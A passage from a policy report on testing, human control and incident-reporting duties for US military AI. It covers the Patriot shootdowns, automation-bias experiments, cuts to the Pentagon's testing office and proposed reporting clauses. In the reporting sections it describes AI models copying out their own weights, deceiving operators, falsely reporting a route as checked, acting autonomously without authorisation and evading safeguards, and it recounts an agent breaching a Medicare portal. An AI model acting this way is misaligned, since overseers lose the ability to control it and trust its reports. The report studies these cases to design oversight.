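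The test can also reject good systems. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would still fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. Programme managers therefore have some reason to complain about a rule that allows no failures in so many trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Flying the same route past the same tank 299 times is closer to one trial than to 299. If the army wants the same assurance separately for desert, forest, snow and city, it needs 299 trials in each, or 1,196 in all. Even a failure rate below 1% may be too high, because a system that makes 1,000 recommendations a day could still make up to ten bad ones.

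### Retesting after an update

Updating a weapon's model can invalidate the evidence from the 299 trials, because they tested the old version. Repeating them at ten a day would take 30 days, so if the supplier updated the model every month, testing would always be about one version behind.

The manual requires the programme manager to decide in advance which changes will trigger new operational tests, including outside changes such as a new sensor or enemy tactic. Testers must also support ways to detect changes in the incoming data and to return to an earlier version if performance gets worse.

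Some of the old evidence may still be usable. The manual suggests differential testing, in which engineers run similar pieces of software on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. Suppose the old model passed its 299 trials, and the new one gives the same answer as the old on 2,995 recorded inputs, a comparison a computer can make overnight. The new model probably disagrees with the old one less than 0.1% of the time, so its failure rate should be below 1.1%. This result combines two 95% claims, so it holds with at least 90% confidence.

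Testing an update on recordings only works if the recordings still resemble the battlefield. It works badly for updates meant to change many answers. It also doesn't test how users react, and they may react differently to the same answer if the update makes the software faster or changes its screen.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen. Patriot used rules that engineers had written, not a model that had learned from data. But its crews, like the users of many AI systems, had very little time to question a confident classification.

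Early on 23 March, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading towards the battery. The battery's crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

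The British board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the fullest available picture of the air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, covered false alarms too little, and taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

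A day or two later, an American F-16 pilot received a radar-lock warning and fired a missile at the source, which turned out to be a Patriot radar. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

On 2 April, Patriot made a different mistake, classifying an American Navy F/A-18 near Karbala as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how officers ordered the launchers to "ready" so that they could fire if necessary. The officers did not mean this as an order to attack, but the system was in automatic mode and fired two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

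The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance. Patriot had done well at its main task, engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave the batteries millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low failure rate could lead to deaths. The board found that the system operated largely automatically and recommended more human oversight.

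More trials alone might not have prevented the shootings. Exercises before the war had already exposed weaknesses in identifying friendly aircraft, but the Pentagon had not fixed them. A test of human control could also have measured how many crews held fire when presented with a friendly aircraft that had a silent transponder and a missile-like course.

Operators can also wrongly reject a machine's output. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine Army and Navy air-defence incidents alongside accidents involving Tesla cars and airliners. They argue that better training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when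 they should question it.

### How to test human control

Having a person approve each attack is a safeguard only if that person catches some of the system's errors. Testers can measure this by planting errors and counting how many the users find.

To test the hypothetical tool that ranks 50 buildings for attack, testers recruit 40 officers and give each a list of 50 recommendations containing two planted errors. One is a school that the tool has labelled as a barracks, and the other is a building that an armed group left a month ago. Half the officers get 30 seconds per recommendation and the others get three minutes.

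| | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that officers caught | 16 (40%) | 32 (80%) |
| Bad approvals per 1,000 recommendations, if the tool is wrong 4% of the time | 24 | 8 |

The commander could use these results to set a minimum review time or limit the number of recommendations each officer handles. The testers should also count how many correct recommendations the officers rejected, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every planted error but make the tool useless.

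Testers can examine the information on the screen in the same way, by showing some officers only a score and others the score with the original image and its date. If the second group is much better at noticing the abandoned building, the screen design is at fault. Telling officers to be more careful would not fix this, because the software hides the date from them.

A test that plants two errors in every 50 recommendations probably makes officers look more careful than they are, because people who have just caught one error will look for the next. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving a model can therefore make its users worse at catching the errors that remain.

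To imitate a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, testers would need 40,000 recommendations to plant 40 errors. Airports address this problem with software that occasionally inserts a picture of a fake weapon into an X-ray scan and tells the screener afterwards. Armed forces could similarly plant errors during months of exercises, provided that the software always revealed each one before anyone could act on it.

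Testers should separately test the ability to stop a system by measuring the time between the operator's decision to stop it and the moment it stops. They should repeat the test while jamming the radio link, because the loitering munition's abort button would be useless in the jammed areas for which the Army added the autonomous mode.

### Experiments on automation bias

In 2024, Michael Horowitz, who had presented Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on automation bias. In 2022 they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had finished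 its testing.

People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They had a 25% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make users too trusting. However, changing an answer was sometimes right, and the participants were members of the public with no military training.

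In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. The adjusted estimates for trials in which it was wrong are 8.3% and 18.2%.

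The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably exaggerates their distrust. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of the easier rounds should have included advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The cadets' results cover 516 trials, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

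The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). Responding to evidence of testing is sensible, but it becomes dangerous if a supplier replaces the model and keeps the old test certificate, because users will then trust the new version too much.

The study does not establish that military training caused the difference. The two surveys took place three years apart, during which AI became much more familiar, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed their survey. The cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds, scoring 77% against 52%, although the researchers adjusted for this in their estimates. The experiment did not test errors of omission, such as failing to notice a civilian whom the AI had missed. A cadet who spends 12 minutes on a survey may be more alert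 than an officer reviewing targets at the end of a night shift.

### Fewer independent testers

DOT&E can demand such evidence from major programmes, but it now has far fewer staff. The office had 94 staff before Hegseth's memo of May 2025, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The memo cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended contractor support within seven days. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

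Accounts of the cut differ partly because they start from different totals. An official put it at more than 50%, comparing the new limit with the 94 people in post. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian positions before the cut and found that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) puts the reductions at about 74% of staff and nearly 80% of the budget.

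The 2027 budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to Lebanon24 (2026), a news site relaying an article from the magazine Responsible Statecraft. Lebanon24 does not give the starting figure, so the two-thirds may partly reflect cuts already made in 2025. The department's total request for 2027 was $1.5 trillion.

DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes. Its list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266, according to GAO findings reported by Military Times. The list shrank partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. A bigger gap is in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding. DOT&E had received $10.6 million to expand its oversight there, but in February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Staff told GAO that the services could use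 this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

The remaining staff cover more programmes, often outside their own field, and reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. Those gaps are serious for AI weapons because jamming and deception are among the conditions most likely to make a system that tested well fail in combat. GAO also said DOT&E may need a government-run store for digital test data, instead of a contractor-managed one, and more secure space for classified work. GAO identified a risk but did not report that the cuts had led to any faulty weapon reaching troops.

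Outsiders can no longer easily check for themselves, because in 2026 DOT&E moved its annual reports, including old ones, behind a system that requires a Pentagon access card. According to Military Times, an official said the move was made because adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable for some details, but the law requires the office to publish the reports. A shorter public version could leave out those details and still show which systems had failed.

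### A 30-day target for new models

While the testing office was shrinking, House lawmakers proposed a target of deploying AI systems within 30 days of their public release. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee text of May 2026, would require CDAO to create an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" with that objective.

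The 30-day target applies only to "enterprise AI platforms", which serve many parts of the department rather than a single programme or mission. GenAI.mil appears to fit this definition, while a loitering munition does not. CDAO would have to set up security reviews, adversarial tests and a register of each model's versions and performance. It could reuse earlier security paperwork to save time when a supplier releases a small update. Because the 30 days are an objective, the text does not force CDAO to deploy a model that has failed.

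The proposal explicitly keeps all applicable testing rules. But most new models on such platforms will be generative, and DOT&E's manual excludes generative AI. Testing them would therefore depend largely on general software rules and on CDAO guidance, which again consists of self-assessment questions.

The line between office and targeting software could also become less clear. CDAO's Agent Network project aims to put AI agents into command systems such as Maven Smart System, according to Federal News Network. If those agents used a model from a shared platform, a new version released through a route that lawmakers had designed for office tools could reach people who choose targets. Testing the model separately for each use would prevent this.

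The proposal would require CDAO to measure how long it takes to evaluate and deploy models, and to report to Congress every year from 2027 to 2030 on its progress towards the 30-day objective. It would not require CDAO to report how many models it rejected or how many faults users found later. Officials would therefore have more reason to shorten the evaluation and deployment times they report than to improve these other measures.

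The House passed its defence bill in July 2026, according to the Office of the Speaker's *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate the final act, whose prospects were uncertain after the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### The case for faster testing

Hegseth has argued that the department should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops who wait for a perfect system have to fight with the old one in the meantime, and people can die because of the delay. If a new model recognises civilian vehicles much better than the old one, a year of extra testing means another year of mistakes that the new model could have prevented.

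The argument is especially strong for commercial AI. Suppliers release new models every few months, so a slow evaluation may end after the supplier has replaced the model. Software tests can also be fast, since engineers can run thousands of prompts or images overnight, and the manual tells testers to automate as much as possible. For an office assistant whose mistakes are easy to correct, a limited release to a few hundred people would quickly produce more evidence than a long laboratory test.

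Some faults will only appear in use. CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) accepted that nobody can test every operating condition and concluded that testing must continue after fielding. This supports releasing a system early with tight limits on its use, as long as someone monitors it and can withdraw it, but not releasing a weapon that attacks without further human input this way, because its first failure could kill people.

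Better tools could speed up testing without weakening it. In March 2026, the Pentagon asked industry for a test harness, called "Mystic Depot" according to ExecutiveGov. It would help by testing people and AI together as well as separately. Suppose officers alone identify 85% of vehicles correctly, the AI alone 92%, and the two together 90%. The officers would be overruling the AI too often when it was right, and a test of the model alone would not reveal this.

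Another CDAO project, Ender's Foundry, aims to speed up simulation and testing. For physical tests, the House Armed Services Committee text would create a national list of test sites, including universities and private companies, and allow regional test centres. More sites could shorten the wait for a test range, which is one of the delays that automation cannot remove.

Tests of human control need not take long either. The hypothetical trial with 40 officers would take about 58 hours of their time in total, so the Army could run it within a week. The trial would need specialists to plant believable errors and interpret the results, but the Pentagon has been cutting the office that does this kind of work.

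## Writing testing and reporting duties into contracts

Testers can't plant errors in a targeting tool, or compare a new model with the old one, unless the supplier gives them access. GAO found that agencies mostly buy AI as a service, often as software that the supplier runs on its own computers. The buyer then has only the access and information that the contract provides.

In another purchase, FEMA wanted generative AI to help write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. It ordered the software through an existing contract to meet its deadlines, which limited the AI terms it could add. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the supplier to run tests after the award.

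### What the buyer needs from the supplier

A military buyer needs at least five things in writing:

- Test access: the right to test the exact version that troops will use, including with red teams.
- Logs: records of each input, output and action, with the model's version number, for long enough to investigate a failure.
- Notice of changes: a warning before the supplier retrains or replaces the model, and the option to keep the old version until testers have checked the new one.
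- Known limits: the conditions in which the model fails, and those in which nobody has tested it.
- A duty to report: a deadline for telling the buyer about failures, attacks and dangerous behaviour.

If a contract does not explicitly cover model changes, the supplier may replace the model that the testers approved. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) lists model replacement among the questions that contracting officers now ask. An update could count as a change outside the contract's scope, an event that affects data rights, or ordinary software maintenance, and the supplier has an interest in calling it maintenance.

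The General Services Administration has gone further in its own purchases of language models. Its new clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, requires notice of model changes and incidents (Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026)). But the clause excludes logs and metadata from the "data outputs" that count as government data (Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026)), so an agency that wants logs should ask for them separately.

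The company that signs the contract may also know little about the model, because one firm may build it, another host it and a third connect it to the army's software. Under the GSA clause, the contractor remains responsible even if it doesn't control the model. But it relies on the developer to tell it about changes and incidents, so its agreement with the developer has to include the same duties.

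### The existing cyber clause

The Pentagon already requires many suppliers to report cyber incidents quickly. The requirement is in *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to the government-wide buying rules. It applies when an incident affects a supplier's unclassified system that handles sensitive defence information, the information itself, or the supplier's ability to provide support that the contract designates as critical.

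The supplier must report the incident within 72 hours of discovering it. It must identify which computers, data and accounts the intruder may have compromised, and send any malicious software it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center. It must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the report and give investigators access if they ask. Subcontractors that handle the same kind of information have the same duties.

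Much of this would suit AI incidents, especially the duty to preserve evidence. However, the clause defines a cyber incident as "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that compromise or could harm an information system or its contents. The supplier must therefore report the theft of sensitive Army images from its server. It does not have to report that a vehicle classifier began to label ambulances as military trucks after the supplier retrained it, or that a planning assistant gave an officer false confirmation that it had checked a route, because nobody attacked a network in either case.

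AI agents, which act on computers by themselves, are a harder case. The definition does not require a person to take the action, so an agent that broke into protected files on its supplier's own network could trigger the duty, but one that broke into somebody else's network probably would not, unless the break-in also harmed the supplier's protected systems or critical support.

The reporting duty stayed in force in July 2026, when a memo from the Department of War (2026) suspended the next phase of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the scheme for checking that suppliers meet security standards. Suppliers must still follow the cyber clause, but the requirement for outside assessments is on hold while the department reviews the scheme, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding And Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). A rule proposed in June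 would extend 72-hour reporting to civilian agencies' suppliers, but like the existing duty, it concerns sensitive information, not the behaviour of models.

### The duties in the 2026 NDAA

Congress addressed AI security and assessment in three sections of the 2026 NDAA, which became law on 18 December 2025.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide AI security policy | 16 June 2026 |
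| 1512 | Report to Congress on how well its AI security works | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Update Congress on a security framework for AI suppliers | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Finish that framework and put it into contracts | None |
| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish a standard assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

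The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers the Defense Department's own conduct. It requires a department policy that addresses tampering, data leaks, stolen models and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department under a contract or another kind of agreement. Its security framework must include continuous monitoring and "incident reporting procedures", and the defence secretary must then amend DFARS "or take other similar action" so that suppliers follow it. This is the clearest legal basis in the act for an AI reporting clause.

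The framework is still more a basis for reporting attacks than failures. It is meant to protect AI from theft, tampering, poisoned data and disloyal staff, so a clause based on it might not cover a model that became unreliable without interference. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Hegseth had already declared in his January strategy that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", so Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress will have to watch how the department weighs the two. Congress also wanted the framework to build on CMMC where feasible, but the department has since suspended CMMC's next phase.

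The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) comes closest to a general testing duty. It puts the head of CDAO in charge of a team whose framework must cover performance standards, documentation, testing, security and the ethical principles. But the duty to assess systems applies only to "major" ones, which must be in operational use, have at least 500 users in the department each year, and be connected to an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm.

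A tool with 40 users that ranks buildings for attack would be exempt, however many attacks it influenced, while a widely used office assistant could qualify. Basumallik and colleagues similarly argue that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. A better test would cover any system that has at least 500 users or plays any role in lethal targeting.

It is unclear whether the department met the deadlines that have passed. The act requires it to inform congressional committees, not the public. The department had a starting point for the security policy in its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which covers systems that contractors run on its behalf. However, the guide lets each organisation choose which measures to apply and sets no expectations for how well a model should perform.

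Staff shortages cast doubt on the assessments. Military Times reported in October 2026 that CDAO had told GAO it was unlikely to fill vacancies during its restructuring. GAO also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's earlier responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. Even a fully staffed team could not properly assess a commercial model without test access, which Section 1533 does not require suppliers to provide.

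### The reporting clause in Senator Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a more specific duty in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which she introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026. Section 5 would make suppliers of "frontier" AI models report incidents as a term of their contracts. Frontier models are general-purpose or other large-scale models that the defence secretary designates as significant for national security. New contracts would include the clause from 30 days after the bill became law, and the defence department would have 90 days to add it to existing ones.

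The U.S. Senate text lists seven kinds of incident. "Weights" are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

| Incident | First report due after discovery |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including a model's own attempt to copy them out, and credible evidence of attempts or weaknesses | 72 hours |
| An attempt by a foreign adversary to obtain or influence sensitive information or systems, for example through a supplier's staff | 72 hours |
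| A compromise of the software, hardware, cloud or data supply chain that could affect the model | 72 hours |
| Poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, hidden instructions, safety filters, monitoring or updates | 72 hours |
| Discovery of a serious vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls | 7 days |
| "Materially concerning" model behaviour that the supplier had not disclosed | 7 days |
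| Any other incident for which the secretary decides that timely notice is necessary | Not specified |

The category for model behaviour differs most from the cyber clause. It covers deceptive behaviour, unauthorised autonomous action and evasion of safeguards. It also covers much greater ability to carry out cyber attacks, capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons, and automated research towards more powerful AI. A supplier would therefore have to report some new capabilities even if its model had not used them against anyone.

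The bill does not define "deceptive" or "unauthorised". Suppose an agent that plans supply convoys cannot open a road map but still reports that it has checked the road. Engineers could call this deception or a software fault. A supplier would also have to report behaviour that "a reasonable person" would think likely to be material. The department would have to issue guidance with examples within 90 days, but new contracts could contain the clause up to 60 days before the guidance was due, so early reports would probably vary widely.

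The exception for disclosed behaviour could be too generous. A supplier might state before winning the contract that its model "may occasionally give deceptive answers" and later argue that it need not report any individual deception. The department could prevent this by requiring suppliers to disclose how often a behaviour occurs and in what conditions, then report any serious case or marked increase.

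The different deadlines make some sense, because an intruder may still be inside the network, whereas engineers may need several days to reproduce strange behaviour in a laboratory. But an agent acting without permission in a live operation is as urgent as an intruder. Suppliers could reasonably have 72 hours to report behaviour in actual use, since the first report need only include what they know at the time, and seven days to report laboratory findings.

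Each report would describe the incident, its dates, the affected model and the suspected cause. It would state whether anyone had accessed or altered the weights, training data, hidden instructions, source code or safety systems. The supplier would also estimate the effect on military missions, describe its response and list any other federal agencies it had told. It would send updates as it learned more.

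The first report would go to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The secretary would then have to pass it to:

- the contracting officer;
- CDAO;
- the department's chief information officer;
- the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment;
- the National Security Agency's AI Security Center;
- the head of Cyber Command.

The secretary could add others, but the list leaves out DOT&E and the commanders who are using the model. A commander planning the next day's attacks needs the warning sooner than most of these offices do. The bill also sets no deadline for circulating a report within the department.

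The draft would require the secretary to notify both armed services committees within seven days of receiving a first report, or of the department itself discovering an incident. Congress would therefore learn of stolen weights within 10 days of the supplier discovering the theft, and of concerning behaviour within 14. The notification clause mistakenly refers to reports under the subsection on guidance instead of the one on deadlines.

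Section 5, the Senate clause, has two larger gaps. First, it does not cover specialised models unless the secretary designates them, so the supplier of a small vehicle classifier might never have to report that the classifier had misidentified a school bus. A House proposal would cover unintended harm caused by any AI system. Second, unlike the cyber clause, Section 5 does not explicitly require contractors to bind their subcontractors. A developer that supplied its model only through another company could argue that it had no contract with the department and so no duty to report.

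### The Medicare breach as a test

A reporting deadline could shorten delays like the one in a civilian case in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

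If Gillibrand's clause had applied to the agent's supplier, the breach would probably have counted as unauthorised autonomous action, which must be reported within seven days of discovery. A supplier that discovered a 30 June breach the same day would have had to report it by 7 July. Even if the breach happened as late as 30 June and the government heard as early as 1 September, the delay was nine weeks.

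But the seven days start when the supplier discovers the breach, not when it happens. If the supplier had noticed only on 28 August, a report on 4 September would have been on time. A deadline therefore does little unless the contract also requires the supplier to monitor its agents and log what they do. The buyer could set a separate limit on how long a serious action may go unnoticed, and test whether the supplier meets it by having a red team make an agent misbehave.

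The clause might not have helped Australia, because reports would go to the Pentagon and neither the supplier nor the department would have to tell the owner of the breached system. If an agent working for the American military entered an allied ministry's network, the ally could wait just as long. A contract could fix this by requiring the supplier to warn the owner of any outside system that its model enters without permission, unless the warning would expose a secret operation.

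Gillibrand's wording also covers incidents involving a supplier's AI without requiring that the military was using it at the time. The Pentagon could therefore learn of a breach by an AI agent in civilian use, which would be useful if a military headquarters used the same model. Under the existing cyber clause, a supplier would usually not have to report a breach of somebody else's portal.

### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

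In the Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, however, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also called for models without usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". A primary criterion for choosing suppliers would be the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release.

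It also obliges programme managers to require modular designs with documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the main supplier's help. This could help with oversight, because a department that can easily change models is in a stronger position when a supplier refuses to allow a test or explain a failure. The 30-day criterion works against oversight, because a supplier that held a model back for more testing could lose business.

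*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that the "any lawful use" wording shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. If a supplier cannot forbid a use it considers unsafe, the department has to find out for itself whether the model is fit for that use, which requires more test access and fuller disclosure of known limits. Yet the strategy lists testing and contracting among the "blockers" to eliminate. Hegseth's team for waiving non-statutory requirements could set aside a reporting duty that existed only in department policy, but not the 2026 NDAA.

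Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sought assurances in its agreement that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) reports that in late March a federal district court declared the Pentagon's punitive measures unlawful and temporarily blocked them.

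The democratic argument for the government's position is that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the armed forces may do, and a company's terms of use should not overrule them. The practical argument is that a commander cannot stop during an operation to ask whether a supplier approves. The government also told the courts that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

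On the other side, a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a use can be lawful without being safe. Surveillance law may also have gaps that AI makes easier to exploit. A company can normally choose what it sells, and the government can buy from someone else if it dislikes the terms. These are reasons against punishing a company for refusing to sell, but they do not justify a company changing the terms after the military has come to depend on its product.

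In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the argument about the company's influence over its models. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

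The appeals court's concern is reasonable, because a supplier that can alter a model remotely can change how a military system performs. But the same concern applies to any company that hosts or updates a model, including one that accepts every lawful use. Contract terms would reduce the risk more directly. For example, the department could keep a fixed version on its own computers and block any update it hasn't approved. The contract could also permit "any lawful use" and still require the supplier to list the uses for which it considers the model unreliable. Officials would still decide how to use the model, and they would have the information they need to do so.

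### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers worry first about secrecy. An incident report could reveal how a company protects its model weights or what an unreleased model can do, and under Gillibrand's bill the report would go to at least seven offices. The bill would require procedures to protect trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities, and would not waive legal privilege. The cyber clause has worked on similar terms for years, and it limits how the government may share information that identifies a supplier. The need for secrecy justifies restricting who sees the technical details, but it does not justify withholding the warning.

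The law firm Wiley calls the House proposal's definitions "incredibly broad" in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), and suggests that suppliers may hesitate to share unfinished models if they have to report every weakness. That would harm testing, because faults are cheapest to fix early. The department could exempt faults that its own testers find in a prototype, since it already knows about them, and apply the full reporting duty once troops start using the system.

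The cost of these duties matters most to small companies, which may have to negotiate with a model's developer for basic information. GSA's clause spares some of them by excluding products in which the language model is incidental. Gillibrand's clause mainly concerns large developers, but it covers any company that "provides" a frontier model, which could include a small reseller. The sensible duty for such a firm is to pass on the developer's reports promptly and to report any incidents it sees itself.

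The objection about liability is harder to answer. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The National Law Review warns suppliers that they risk such cases if they overstate a model's accuracy, imply they tested it in conditions where they did not, or fail to disclose known limits. A report that a model fails in snow could lead an investigator to ask whether the company knew this when it bid, so the company's lawyers would have reason to make the report as vague as possible.

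Congress could provide that a prompt, accurate report is not in itself a breach of contract, while leaving the company liable for earlier false statements and for concealment. Complete immunity would be a bad solution, because a company could exaggerate to win the contract and confess once it had been paid. Suppliers would also be safer if they disclosed a product's limits before the award, when the buyer could still restrict its use or choose another.

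The Pentagon's October guidance on "unbiased" AI already sets a deadline of 15 business days tied to a model's outputs. The guidance also applies to subcontractors, according to MeriTalk. The department could use the same kind of contract terms, with a much shorter deadline, for a model that deceives its operator or acts without permission.

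## Deciding what counts as an AI incident

When a contract or law requires people to report AI incidents, they will report only events that fit its definition. Suppose a targeting tool wrongly recommends a civilian vehicle once in every 1,000 recommendations, and officers catch 95% of those errors. Over 20,000 recommendations, they will reject about 19 civilian vehicles and approve an attack on one. If the definition covers only harm, the army will get one report, after the attack. If it also covers near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, the army will get about 20 reports, the first probably within the first few thousand recommendations.

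No federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*. Two bills would create one for the armed forces, but they define an incident differently. Neither was law in mid-November 2026, when congressional staff were still negotiating the defence bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). For now, the main rules on what units must report are those for accidents.

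### Mishaps

The US military calls an accident that it must report a "mishap", meaning an unplanned event that kills or injures someone, makes them ill or damages property. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, amended 2019) contains the rules. The Naval Safety Command publishes the five mishap classes, with the cost thresholds that took effect in October 2019.

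| Class | Property damage | Death or injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to just under $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital as inpatients |
| C | $60,000 to just under $600,000 | Injury that keeps someone off work after the day or shift when it happened |
| D | $25,000 to just under $60,000 | Other recordable injury or illness, such as one that needs more than first aid |
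| E | Less than $25,000 | Any other injury |

These classes are easy to apply because two officers who look at the same repair bill will usually choose the same one, and neither has to decide whether the equipment contained AI.

But the classes measure consequences, and the same fault can have very different ones. If a steering fault sends a drone boat into a pier and does $20,000 of damage, the mishap is Class E. If the boat hits a ship and does $3 million of damage, it is Class A. If the boat misses both, there is no mishap, although engineers could learn as much about the fault from the miss as from either collision.

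A wrong recommendation that harms nobody has no class either. An officer could still report it, because the services accept reports of hazards and near misses. But an officer who has just rejected one building and has 49 more to review may not think of the rejection as a safety matter.

An attack on the wrong building may also be missing from safety records. The crew meant to fire, so the military would normally treat the attack as civilian harm or a possible breach of the law of war, not as an accident. A targeting tool's errors, whether harmless or deadly, could therefore be missing from the mishap statistics.

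### The House definition

The House Armed Services Committee published a four-part definition of a "covered AI incident" in May 2026, in section 1501 of a subcommittee's draft for the 2027 NDAA. By the time the full committee reported the bill on 15 June, the provision had become section 1502 and the definition had six parts. In that version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a covered AI incident is an event in which an AI system:

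- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its authorised parameters or its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades a mission's performance or reliability, either in real use or in a realistic test environment;
- fails to respond when an operator orders it to disengage;
- could have caused significant unintended harm in reasonably foreseeable circumstances;
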